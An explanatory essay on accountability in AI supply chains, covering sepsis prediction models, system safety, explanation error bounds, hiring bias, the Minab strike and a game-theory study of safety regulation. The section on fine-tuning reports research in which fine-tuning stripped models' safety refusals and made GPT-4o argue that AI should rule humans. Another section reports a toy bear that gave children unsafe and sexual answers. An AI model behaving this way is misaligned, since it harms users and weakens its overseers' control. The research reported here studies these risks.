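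| Only before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The same model looks excellent in the top row and no better than guessing in the bottom one. Its inputs included antibiotics, and an order for antibiotics is good evidence of sepsis, but it comes from a doctor who already suspects it. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, some sign of treatment appeared before the patient met the formal criteria. Part of the fall in performance may simply be because a patient's record holds less information early in a stay.

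Epic disputed the 2021 study, objecting that the researchers had chosen a low threshold for alarms, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The hospital's operations committee had chosen that threshold for its own alarms, and the score of 6 was within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. A higher threshold would have meant fewer false alarms but even more missed patients, and AUROC does not depend on the threshold. The better defence of Epic is that results varied by hospital. Outside tests of this version have found AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), so at least one found roughly what Epic had advertised.

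### The second version of the sepsis model

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) describes it as a different type of model, trained locally using Sepsis-3, an international clinical definition of sepsis. Each hospital can fine-tune it on data from its own past patients.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. All four had fine-tuned it before putting it to use, and they kept version 1 running silently for comparison. For each health system, the researchers found the score that would catch 60% of sepsis cases and counted how many alarms at that score were right.

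| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

This is an improvement on version 1, which had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients and was right in only 7% to 14% of its alarms. Version 2 did nearly as well as it did overall, at 0.80 to 0.90, when the outside researchers counted only predictions made before doctors showed any sign of suspecting sepsis. Epic's own figures for version 2, 0.83 to 0.86, are close to the researchers' figures.

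Still, a smaller share of a model's alarms is right where a disease is rarer, if its error rates are the same. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC of the four, but a smaller share of its alarms was right than in Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. With Oregon's rate of sepsis and the same error rates, about half of MetroHealth's alarms would have been right. One hospital also can't safely copy another's threshold, because the score that catches 60% of cases is far higher at Emory than at Michigan.

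Version 2 also can't give reliable predictions in the first hour of a visit unless a blood count is available. The researchers had to exclude 30.1% of the sepsis cases at Michigan for this reason, so the figures for the four systems leave out some of the patients who became ill fastest. The study also did not measure whether the alarms saved lives. It counted patients as having sepsis only if they were eventually treated, so a case that every doctor missed would count as no sepsis.

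Some hospitals still lack even this improvement. According to Epic, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 in August 2025, and more than 100 organisations were still using version 1.

### Accidents in which no part fails

The cost algorithm predicted cost, and the sepsis model predicted the outcome that Epic had trained it on, so neither had malfunctioned. Engineers in the field of system safety have long studied accidents like these in aircraft, factories and power plants. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies the lessons of Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of the field, to AI. Leveson defines a hazard as a state of the whole system that will lead to an accident if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. Safety then means keeping the system out of such states, and highly reliable parts are neither necessary nor sufficient for that.

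*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) gives two examples in which a system's accuracy does not determine whether its use is safe. Airline weather forecasts are often wrong, but flights remain safe because new measurements correct the forecasts and pilots train for sudden changes. A facial recognition system can work perfectly and still help someone persecute a minority.

A fatal crash in Florida in 2016 fits this view. A Tesla Model S was driving on Autopilot when a truck crossed the highway in front of it, and the car did not brake. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Tesla had not designed the system to recognise a truck crossing in this way, so it had not malfunctioned in the ordinary sense. The board also found that the design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods, against Tesla's own guidance. The driver could have overridden the system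 at any time, as Raji and Dobbe (2020) point out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, but wasn't ready to do so.

A good record in one setting can also create false confidence in another. Kroll and colleagues recount that when Boeing added a subsystem to its 737 MAX 8 airliner, it told regulators that the subsystem's success in a military tanker was enough evidence that it was safe. The airliner differed from the tanker in important ways, Boeing did not explain the differences to pilots, and fatal accidents followed.

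With Leveson's approach, engineers can check more than the model. In Dobbe's summary, whoever or whatever controls a process needs a goal that includes safety limits, the power to act, a way to observe the process, and an accurate picture of how it works. The care programme that relied on cost was weak on observation, because insurance claims don't record untreated illnesses. In a divided supply chain, different organisations handle these four requirements. Data collectors determine what the system can observe, the model maker supplies much of its picture of the process, and the hospital sets the goal and acts.

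People who work where a model is used can also stop a poor model from doing harm. Raji and Dobbe describe a cancer adviser built on IBM's Watson, on which a Texas cancer centre spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law blocked access to patient records, so the system drew on official guidelines and published studies. Its advice was often too general to be useful, and it could not adapt when results from only a few patients on a new drug changed how lung cancer was treated. The doctors never trusted it enough to use it on real patients, so it harmed none, and the centre closed the project.

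### What a maker can find out from the model alone

Dobbe goes on to argue that no AI model can be safe in isolation and that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms. Makers can still learn a good deal from testing models by themselves. Dobbe accepts that engineers can analyse reliability in the model alone, and Kroll and colleagues call such tests necessary. Some dangers also carry over from a model to the products built on it. If a language model can give accurate instructions for making a weapon, many products built on it may be able to do the same, and the maker can discover this without knowing who its customers are.

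Face analysis is a good example of what such tests can achieve. Suresh and Guttag describe research showing that commercial programs did much worse on women with dark skin than on other people. The usual test collections had hidden the problem because such women appeared in only 7.4% of the pictures in one and 4.4% in another. The researchers found the fault by testing the programs on a better selection of faces, without having to study the programs in use. Other developers have since tested theirs on more balanced collections.

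The two medical cases also give the makers' side some support, because both companies could have run a better test if they had thought harder about what hospitals needed the score for, or had asked them. The company behind the cost algorithm had national data that showed the bias as soon as somebody looked for it. Epic could have left out predictions made after treatment had begun.

But neither company could have learned from the model alone which threshold a hospital committee would choose, or how many false alarms a nurse would tolerate before ignoring them. A bad result in the maker's tests is therefore a strong reason to worry, but a good result is much weaker evidence of safety until someone adds facts about where the model will be used.

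### When the customer changes the model

Even a thorough safety test applies only to the version of the model the maker tested. Makers of large language models train them to refuse dangerous requests and check that they do, but many then let customers fine-tune them. Fine-tuning changes the same internal numbers that produce the refusals. The customer's examples usually train the model to do the customer's task well, and they may do nothing to preserve the refusals.

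Qi, Zeng and colleagues tested the effect in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and a chat model from Meta's Llama 2 family on several kinds of data, and compared the models' answers to harmful requests before and after. Training on a small number of harmful examples undid most of the refusals. Training on popular collections of everyday instructions and answers, which were not designed to cause harm, also made both models more likely to comply with harmful requests. This effect was smaller, but it is more worrying for ordinary customers.

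In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues used much narrower data to fine-tune several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, to write code with security flaws without telling the user. Afterwards, GPT-4o sometimes gave hostile or dangerous answers to questions unrelated to programming. For instance, it argued that AI should rule over humans. When the researchers repeated the training with the same flawed code, but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security, the hostile answers did not appear. A customer who collected the code without the stated reason would have lost the part of the data that prevented those answers.

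Both studies looked for such effects, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, so their results are a poor guide to how often ordinary fine-tuning does damage today. Mixing examples of safe behaviour into the customer's data can reduce the damage, and fine-tuning often makes a model better at its job. All four health systems in the 2026 sepsis study had fine-tuned the model on their own patients' data, and it worked reasonably well, although the study could not show how well it would have worked without fine-tuning.

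A customer can't assume that the maker's safety results still hold after fine-tuning. The company behind a medical transcription app would check whether its fine-tuned model still gets drug names right. It might not think to check whether the model still refuses to help someone plan an overdose, because the base model already refused when the company bought access to it. If the company fine-tunes the model on the maker's machines, the maker can screen the data and repeat its safety tests, but it may not know enough medicine to judge the app's summaries. If the company downloads the model and trains it on its own computers, the maker may never learn that a new version exists.

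## Why do these harms go unnoticed for so long?

Epic's sepsis model had been on the market for about three years when outside researchers published the test in which it missed two thirds of sepsis patients. Staff at hundreds of hospitals worked with its alarms, and some must have seen it miss a patient. But nobody expects such a model to be perfect, so a doctor can conclude very little from one missed patient.

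A harm can last for years when the people who see it can't tell what caused it and their reports don't reach anyone who could. Dividing the work among organisations makes both problems more likely. A trained model doesn't record which supplier introduced a fault, deployers often don't know who supplied their suppliers, and firms that receive complaints tend not to pass them on.

### Why a fault is hard to trace

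When a car's brakes fail, an investigator can remove the brake unit, see who made it and test it separately. A trained model can't be taken apart this way. Hopkins and colleagues compare ordinary components to Lego bricks, which keep their shape and colour in whatever they're used to build, and AI components to the ingredients of a blended soup. In the transcription app, the base model's training text and both hospitals' records helped set the same internal numbers, so if the app often gets doses wrong, its engineers can't find the part that came from one hospital.

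Formally, a model is non-modular if a different set of procedures, from the making of each upstream component to the final fine-tuning, would have produced a model that behaves in the same way. Its behaviour is then not enough to identify the procedures that were actually used. If an app drops the word "not" from its summaries, the error might come from hurried notes at one hospital, the base model, or the app company's fine-tuning. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI systems also increasingly learn from each other's outputs, which makes an original source even harder to recover.

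An investigator who has more than the finished model has a better chance of finding what caused a mistake. The app company could fine-tune a second copy without the first hospital's records and see whether the mistake disappears. It can't do the same with the base model, because it has neither the original text nor the money to retrain it.

A supplier's choices can also affect a product in ways the customer would hardly recognise. Hopkins and colleagues trained more than 10,000 small image models on photographs of land birds and water birds, each shown against land or water. In this experiment, a fair model names the bird without treating the two backgrounds differently. The researchers trained base models under fairness requirements of different kinds and strengths, then fine-tuned each one under a customer's requirement. The stronger the original requirement, the more accuracy the fine-tuned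 models lost for the same level of fairness. The kind of requirement the supplier used affected this trade-off more than the kind the customer used.

The researchers also show mathematically that fine-tuning can remove the property the base model's maker wanted and still leave the customer with the worse trade-off. A customer who tested only for that property would conclude that the maker's choice had no lasting effect, and would probably blame the poor accuracy on its own data. The researchers fine-tuned only the last layer of each model, so a customer who can retrain the whole model may be less constrained.

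### Suppliers out of sight

A firm normally knows whom it buys from, but not whom its suppliers buy from. Hopkins and colleagues describe this by counting steps up the chain. A firm that can see *m* steps upstream cannot see connections between components further away. The transcription app's double use of one hospital's records is one such connection.

Hidden connections can also make a safety check worthless. Suppose a clinic doubts its transcription app and compares its output with a competing app's. Both transcripts name the same drug, so the clinic stops worrying. But if the two companies fine-tuned the same base model, the apps may agree only because they inherited the same mistake. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues warn of such shared errors when many products depend on a few models and datasets.

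Some chains also loop back on themselves. Companies use a language model to write articles, the model's maker later collects those articles from the web, and the next version learns from them. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues imagine a more troubling loop at a bank that identifies customers by voice. A fraudster with a cloned voice calls more often than the real customer, and the bank's system learns from the calls. Eventually it may accept the clone and reject the customer. This hypothetical case illustrates how a system's own records can make a fault look normal.

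AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, add another difficulty. Reed and colleagues explain that an agent can use other AI systems and tools while it works, some of which may be untrustworthy. The user of an ordinary product could in principle ask for a list of its suppliers before buying it, but an agent may pick some of its suppliers in the middle of a task.

### Explanations passed along a chain

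If nobody can see the whole chain, each supplier could still explain its own part and pass the explanation on. An employer might need these explanations to tell an applicant why its software rejected them. Hopkins and colleagues worked out how passing explanations along the chain affects their accuracy.

In this set-up, a hiring tool scores an applicant using *x*, a list of numbers describing the applicant, and the output of a supplier's model, such as a program that rates résumés. The score is *f*(*x*) = *h*(*x*, *p*(*x*)), where *h* is the tool's own model and *p* is the supplier's. The supplier's model may depend on another supplier's in the same way. The tool's developer can examine *h* but has to rely on what the supplier says about *p*.

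The explanations are locally linear, which is a common type. Near one applicant, they approximate a model by a simple formula in which each extra year of experience adds a certain number of points and each exam grade adds some more. Formally, for a model *g* and an input *z*, the explanation is the table of weights *W* for which *W*ᵀ*u* best matches the change in output, *g*(*z* + *u*) − *g*(*z*), averaged over small random changes *u*. A popular method called LIME estimates these weights by trying many slightly altered inputs. The estimate is always a little off because LIME can only try a limited number of them.

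To explain the final score, the developer multiplies the weights from the two explanations, following the chain rule of calculus. If an extra year of experience raises the supplier's rating by 2 points, and each rating point raises the final score by 3, the extra year adds 6 points to the final score. If the weights in both explanations are 10% too high, the developer gets 2.2 × 3.3 = 7.26, which is 21% too high.

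Hopkins and colleagues prove a general version for a straight chain of *d* models. Let *s* be the expected squared error in the explanation of the model furthest upstream, and *t* the expected squared error in the explanation that the final developer gives. Then

*t* ≤ *A*ᵈ⁻¹*s* + *B*(1 + *A* + *A*² + … + *A*ᵈ⁻²)

At each step, a model's weights multiply the error it receives by at most *c*. Its own explanation also contains a new error with variance σ², which multiplies both the accurate part of what the model receives from upstream (of squared size at most *b*) and the received error. The multiplier is therefore *A* = *c* + *k*σ² and the added term is *B* = *bk*σ², where *k* is a dimension of the error table. Repeating the step *d* − 1 times gives the bound.

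The proof assumes that the models change smoothly near the applicant in question and that the limits *b* and *c* hold along the whole chain. It also assumes that the fresh errors are random, have equal variance, average zero and are independent of anything upstream. The printed theorem requires the models' inputs to average zero, but the proof applies that condition to the accumulated errors instead.

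Invented numbers give a feel for the result. In both columns below, the initial error and the added term are 0.01.

| Models in the chain | Largest error if *A* = 2 | Largest error if *A* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.015 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.018 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.019 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.019 |

With a multiplier of 2, the limit on the error grows to 31 times its starting value over five models. With a multiplier of 0.5, it never passes 0.02, however long the chain. The paper describes the growth as exponential, but its formula gives exponential growth only when *A* is greater than 1, meaning that the models tend to amplify errors. The figures are upper limits, not forecasts. Some chains do reach the limit, including one in which every model passes its inputs on unchanged, so even very simple models don't guarantee good explanations.

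Real suppliers could do worse than the theorem allows for. If a firm describes its model a little too favourably, its errors don't average out to zero, and if several firms use the same faulty method, their errors aren't independent.

The final developer could avoid the problem by sending hundreds or thousands of altered applications through the chain and explaining the chain as one model. Hopkins and colleagues assume that developers won't normally do this, because the supplier charges for each request, so the cost could rise by several orders of magnitude. That seems reasonable for routine explanations, but the expense might well be worthwhile for an investigation after a serious complaint.

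### A longer route for the rejected applicant

Hopkins and colleagues also simulated branching chains, in which each model has several suppliers and each of those has several more. Every model was a small neural network trained on artificial data with 12 features, and the models further upstream were larger. They ran 50 trials and explained 100 inputs in each. They compared the explanation a developer would assemble from its suppliers' explanations with one that LIME produced with access to the whole chain.

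The two explanations pointed in increasingly different directions as the chain got longer or wider. The squared difference between them also grew, both at the median input and at the 90th percentile. It seemed to shrink at the 10th percentile, but the differences there were tiny.

The researchers then measured how much a rejected applicant would have to change to get accepted by following each explanation. The assembled explanation consistently required more change, and the gap grew as the chain got longer. In practice, an applicant might spend a year on a course that barely affects the software's decision when a shorter one would have been enough. A misleading explanation also helps to hide faults. An applicant told that they lack experience has no reason to suspect that a résumé program misread their foreign degree.

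This is a toy setting. The models had no real task, and the researchers acknowledge that the training conditions are not necessarily realistic. They add that untrained models would have worked as well, since only the faithfulness of the explanations mattered. The mathematical "distance" in the simulation treats any change to an applicant as possible, but a real applicant can take a course and can't change their age. The simulation supports the claim that explanations get worse as chains grow, but it can't be used to estimate how much worse they get in any actual hiring system.

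Language models can also explain themselves in ordinary sentences rather than arithmetic. Reed and colleagues caution that such an explanation will sound plausible but may have no connection with how the model reached its answer.

### Bias that no supplier can see

Bias is especially easy to miss because it becomes visible only when somebody compares outcomes for many people, and a rejected applicant sees only their own. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) examines why even the companies involved struggle to make this comparison. It reviews earlier research and three laws on hiring software, but takes no new measurements.

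More than 250 AI tools for recruitment and personnel work are now on sale, and an employer may combine several. Sharma and Molamohammadi's main example is a résumé parser, a ranking program and a cut-off score that each look unbiased alone but discriminate together. They don't explain how this would happen, but suppose the parser, which turns résumés into structured data, leaves out people's reasons for gaps in their employment. It does so for everyone, so a test of the parser finds no difference between men and women. Another company's ranking program marks down applicants with unexplained gaps, again regardless of sex. Together, the two programs penalise women who took time off to raise children and explained this in their résumés.

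Small differences can also add up. American employment guidelines use a four-fifths rule, under which a selection rate below 80% of the most successful group's rate counts as evidence of discrimination. Suppose one program passes 80% of men and 68% of women, and a second passes 50% of the men who reach it and 42.5% of the women. Each program selects women at 85% of the rate for men, so each satisfies the rule. But only 28.9% of women get through both programs, compared with 40% of men, a ratio of about 72%, which fails the rule.

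The suppliers and the employer may define fairness differently. One supplier may consider its program fair because it ignores sex, another may aim for equal selection rates, and the employer may check only the four-fifths rule. Common mathematical definitions of fairness generally can't all hold at once, so each company can truthfully report that it passed its own test.

Changes over time make the comparison harder. If women's success rate falls in March, the cause may be a supplier's update or a different mix of applicants, and the employer often can't tell which. Suppliers may not keep old versions of their models, and employers may not record which settings they used, so it may be impossible to rerun the system as it was in February. The data needed for the comparison can also be missing. Suppliers often lack reliable information on applicants' sex or race, and job platforms such as LinkedIn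 and Indeed have no duty to share the data they hold that employers need.

Sharma and Molamohammadi go further and claim that no single party could audit the combined system even if everyone cooperated. That seems too strong for detecting bias. An employer could send pairs of made-up résumés that differ only in the name through the whole system and compare the results, without knowing how it works inside. Field studies of hiring have already used this method to find that applicants with names associated with Black Americans get fewer callbacks. The claim is more convincing about finding the cause of bias and correcting it. The employer can't alter a supplier's model, for example, nor can the supplier change the cut-off the employer uses.

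Employers publish few such tests. New York City requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools, but Sharma and Molamohammadi cite research that found reports from only 5% of employers. A separate analysis of 116 audits found that many lacked demographic data or measured the wrong thing, such as the make-up of the group that advanced instead of how the software treated qualified applicants.

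### Alarms that nobody can interpret

Many deployers use software to monitor a model after its release. It typically compares new data with the training data and raises an alert when they differ. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) reviews 94 studies of such monitoring and argues that most methods cover only the model and leave out everything around it.

One example is a website that predicts which customers are about to leave. Visits by younger people suddenly fall, and an alert goes off. A marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers may have temporarily changed the mix of visitors, in which case the engineers should do nothing. A competitor's sale may have changed how younger people behave, which would mean the model needs retraining. Or somebody may have changed a data format and broken the records. The alert looks the same in all three cases. To tell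 them apart, the engineers need information from the marketing department, people who know the market and the people who maintain the data. If those people work for other companies, the engineers may not know whom to ask.

Engineers often set alert thresholds by personal judgement and record their reasons only in chat messages or private notes, so the next engineer can't tell which alerts matter.

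Other failures trigger no alert. The algorithm that underrated Black patients' needs by predicting cost had a faulty label from the start, so its incoming data could have matched its training data for years without revealing the problem. Checking predictions against outcomes would be better, but outcomes may take months to arrive, and an average over all patients can hide a failure that affects one group.

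### Complaints that stop halfway

A person who uses a finished system can sometimes see at once that something is wrong. Suppose a patient notices a mistake in an AI-generated visit summary and tells the clinic, where a nurse corrects it by hand. Neither the app company nor the maker of the base model learns of the mistake. If the same thing happens at fifty clinics, each one corrects its own record and nobody investigates the cause.

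When someone does pursue a complaint, Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues write, the deployer can blame the model while the model maker blames the way the deployer built it into the product, leaving the injured person to go from one support desk to the next. Because there are few common standards for keeping records, neither company can easily prove the other wrong. This analysis is based on the companies' positions and interests rather than a count of complaints, so it doesn't show how often complaints stall this way. People also have to know that an AI system was involved before they can complain about it, and Sharma and Molamohammadi note that some job applicants don't know.

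### What a model maker can see of its customers

Model makers could in theory spot patterns that no single customer can. If the apps at all fifty clinics depend on one base model, its maker is in the best position to notice that they share a mistake. How much the maker can see depends on how people access the model.

A company that runs its own chatbot handles every conversation on its own computers. Reading them would invade people's privacy, so companies have developed ways to study them in bulk. Anthropic described one such method, Clio, in 2024. A language model summarises conversations without the private details, software groups similar summaries, and analysts see only groups large enough to protect the people in them. OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT likewise used automated classifiers instead of human readers. With such methods, a company can learn that many people ask about medicines,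 or that a group of accounts is sending suspiciously similar requests, but not whether anybody took the wrong dose.

A model's maker sees less when a customer builds the model into its own product. Requests still pass through the maker's computers, but contracts often stop the maker from keeping them. The maker may also see only part of the product. For example, it might receive a transcript and return a summary without learning whether a doctor corrected the summary or acted on it.

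Some customers, including governments, run a model in a private installation that they control, and they keep the records. If the maker has published the model's weights (its internal numbers), anyone can download them and use the model without contacting the maker, who may hear of a harm only from the news.

### A toy bear with unsafe answers

Even when a model's maker supplies it over the internet and has rules for its use, an outsider may be the one who reports a problem. In 2025 the Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), an American consumer organisation, tested four AI toys for its yearly safety report, *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues). One was Kumma, a talking plush bear made by the Singapore company FoloToy. According to Combs (2025), the bear gave testers detailed instructions for lighting a match and sometimes discussed sexually explicit subjects at length,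 in conversations of more than ten minutes.

OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI then suspended FoloToy for breaking its policies. FoloToy carried out an internal safety audit and changed the toy. Both companies acted once PIRG had published its findings, so a lack of power hadn't kept them from acting earlier.

The length of the conversations may partly explain why nobody acted sooner. A quick test with a few questions could easily have missed what the bear would say after ten minutes. Families were also unlikely to report the problem, since a small child may not recognise an unsafe answer and a parent may not be in the room. PIRG found it because its testers looked for it and used the finished toy as a child might.

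### The Minab strike

A model maker may know little about what part, if any, its model played in a disaster, even after the disaster is widely known. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American campaign against Iran, a missile hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed about 120 children. The US military was using Maven Smart System, a targeting platform made by the software company Palantir, which included Anthropic's model Claude.

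In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in an interview that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, because "we don't know exactly how these models were used" (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026). He added that Anthropic's principle was that a human makes the final decision, and that he thought the military had obeyed it. The Next Web objects that a company can't know whether anyone obeyed its principle if it doesn't know how its model was used.

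Press accounts disagree about what Claude did. The Next Web writes that Maven used Claude and other tools to generate and rank targets. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Claude did not directly create targets but worked with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that a chatbot like Claude apparently played no decisive part in choosing the school.

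The causes of the strike are also disputed, although most accounts list outdated information among them. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) explains that the site had changed and the military had not updated its record of it. An analyst had noticed changes at a site in Minab years earlier. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that investigators had two central findings: a note from an analyst was missed, and computer systems did not communicate with each other. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three people told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck outdated intelligence.

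It is less clear how much the software is to blame. Officials told The New York Times that human error was a more likely cause than new technology. The headline of International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) blames the software, but the article lists three contributing factors from an unreleased Pentagon review: reliance on Palantir's system, outdated intelligence, and cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former officials said that AI systems in the war had largely worked as programmed and that the people using them may have been unable to keep up. The military struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

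These explanations can each be partly true. A platform can process an outdated record exactly as its makers intended, and its speed can leave officers less time to question the record. By late November, the Pentagon had still not released the evidence needed to tell whether that happened at Minab. Even if Claude had no part in the error, Anthropic could not have established that from its own information.

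## Does splitting the work reduce what each firm spends on safety?

Even if every firm in an AI supply chain knew what the others knew, they would still have to decide who pays for safety work. A firm that makes a product safer pays the full cost of the improvement but shares the benefit with the other firms in the chain. Each firm may therefore spend less on safety than a single company that owned the whole chain would.

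*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) formalizes this worry as a game, a mathematical model in which each party's best choice depends on what the others do.

### The maker moves first

A model maker builds a base model, and a specialist, such as the company behind the transcription app, adapts it for one field. In the simplest version of the game, safety is a single number and the only thing customers pay for.

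Safety starts at zero. The maker raises it to β₀, and the specialist raises it further, to β₁. The finished product earns *r*β₁, so *r* is the revenue from each unit of safety. The maker receives a share δ of the revenue, between 0 and 1, and the specialist keeps the rest. The numbers *c*₀ and *c*₁ measure how expensive safety work is for the maker and the specialist. Their profits are:

Maker: δ*r*β₁ − *c*₀β₀²

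Specialist: (1 − δ)*r*β₁ − *c*₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Because of the squares, each further improvement costs more than the last. Either firm can also walk away, and then both earn nothing.

The way to solve such a game is to start with the last move. By the time the specialist chooses, β₀ is fixed. One more unit of safety would earn the specialist (1 − δ)*r* and cost it 2*c*₁(β₁ − β₀), so it stops where the two are equal:

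β₁ = β₀ + (1 − δ)*r*/(2*c*₁)

The specialist adds the same amount whatever the maker did. The maker can predict this, so it knows each unit it adds will raise the final level by one unit and earn it δ*r*. It stops adding at β₀ = δ*r*/(2*c*₀).

If *r*, *c*₀ and *c*₁ all equal 1 and the firms share the revenue equally, the maker raises safety to 0.25, the specialist raises it to 0.5, and each makes a profit of 0.1875. A different share would not raise the final level of safety, because with equal costs it only moves effort from one firm to the other.

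A comparison with a single owner follows from Laufer and colleagues' formulas, though they don't make it themselves. A company that did both jobs at the same costs would keep all the revenue, so it would add *r*/(2*c*₀) of safety at the first stage and *r*/(2*c*₁) at the second. Safety would then be 1.0, twice the level the separate firms reach, and profit would be 0.5, compared with 0.375 for the two firms together. The separate firms add less safety because each pays the full cost of its own work but gets only half of the revenue that work brings in.

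### A legal minimum that lowers safety

A regulator might respond by setting a minimum level of safety for the finished product and making the specialist responsible for meeting it. Suppose the minimum is 0.49, just below the 0.5 that the firms already reach. If the maker invests nothing in safety, the specialist must reach 0.49 alone or leave the market. Reaching it costs the specialist 0.2401 and earns it 0.245, so it stays, with almost no profit. The maker now gets 0.245 without spending anything, more than its previous profit of 0.1875. The maker therefore invests nothing, and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

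Laufer and colleagues call this backfiring. Safety falls by only 0.01 in this example, but the fall can be larger. With an equal share, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 on the specialist makes the maker stop investing, and safety falls to the level of that floor. A floor of 0.38 would cut safety by about a quarter.

The result also doesn't depend on the equal share. In the paper's proof, the firms renegotiate after learning of the 0.49 floor and choose the share that maximizes their total profit. The maker's share rises to about 88%. The maker then invests 0.245, nearly as much as before, but the specialist adds only enough to reach 0.49 and makes no profit.

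The table applies the formulas to several other rules, with the share fixed at one half.

| Legal floor | Maker's level | Final safety | Maker's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 on the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1.0 on the specialist | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 on the maker | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 0.5 on the maker, 1.0 on the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

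A strict minimum safety standard for the specialist alone raises safety in this game, but the maker invests just enough to keep the specialist in business and takes all the profit. The specialist then has no reason to prefer this market to any other, and a small rise in its costs would drive it out.

The game attracted press attention when the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a version of the study in July 2026. The headline of Yildirim (2026), *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim*, is too broad. In the example, a floor below 0.375 on the specialist changes nothing, and a floor on the maker alone never backfires. Floors can backfire when they apply mainly to the specialist and are only slightly below what the firms would have done anyway.

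Such floors are plausible because a regulator may base a minimum standard on current practice, or set one standard for several industries, some of which already exceed it. Laufer and colleagues give an example with three specialists in which one common floor reduces safety in all three of their fields.

### Why the firms might want to be regulated

If regulation sets floors of 0.5 for the maker and 1.0 for the specialist, safety reaches the single owner's level and both firms earn more than they would without it. It may seem odd that the firms don't agree to these levels themselves.

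Suppose the firms agree that the maker will raise safety to 0.5 and the specialist will then raise it to 1.0. If the maker keeps its promise, the specialist makes a profit of 0.25 by keeping its own, but 0.3125 by stopping at 0.75. That would leave the maker with a profit of 0.125, less than it earned before the agreement. The maker expects this, so it doesn't keep its promise either, and each firm goes back to adding 0.25 to safety. This is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both gain by cooperating but each does better by not cooperating.

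A law that binds both firms removes the temptation to break a promise about safety. Economists call this a commitment device. A contract could do the same if each firm could check the other's safety work and enforce the terms. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that more complex contracts might do better than the fixed revenue shares they study.

They also suggest that the need for commitment may explain why some companies openly call for regulation. That's possible, but a large company might also welcome rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

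### How general the results are

Neither result depends on the numbers in the example. Laufer and colleagues prove that in every one-attribute game with these squared costs, positive revenue and a share strictly between 0 and 1, there is a floor that lowers safety when it applies only to the specialist. That floor has to be below the safety level the firms would reach without regulation, since a product that meets a higher floor can't be less safe than before.

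The reason is clearest when the specialist would stay in the market even if the maker invested nothing. Suppose the floor is a small amount ε below the unregulated level. If the maker cuts its investment to zero, it loses δ*r*ε in revenue but saves all of *c*₀β₀². It gains whenever ε is less than δ*r*/(4*c*₀). In the example, this threshold is 0.125, which gives the lower limit of 0.375.

The theorem about helpful regulation has the same conditions. If the regulator sets the maker's floor ε above its unregulated level and the specialist's floor 2ε above its own, the maker gains δ*r*ε − *c*₀ε² and the specialist gains (1 − δ)*r*ε − *c*₁ε². Both gains are positive if ε is small enough. Floors of 0.5 and 1.0 correspond to an ε of 0.25, and each firm gains 0.0625.

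In a fuller version of the game, customers pay for performance as well as safety. A June 2025 revision of the paper adds general theorems for this fuller game. For each firm, let *c*ₚ and *c*ₛ be the costs of performance and safety, and let *h* measure how they interact. If *h* is positive, working on one makes the other more expensive. Let *r*ₚ and *r*ₛ be the revenue from a unit of each. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak floor on the specialist backfires if, for both firms,

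*h* < min(√(*c*ₚ*c*ₛ), *c*ₚ*r*ₛ/*r*ₚ, *c*ₛ*r*ₚ/*r*ₛ)

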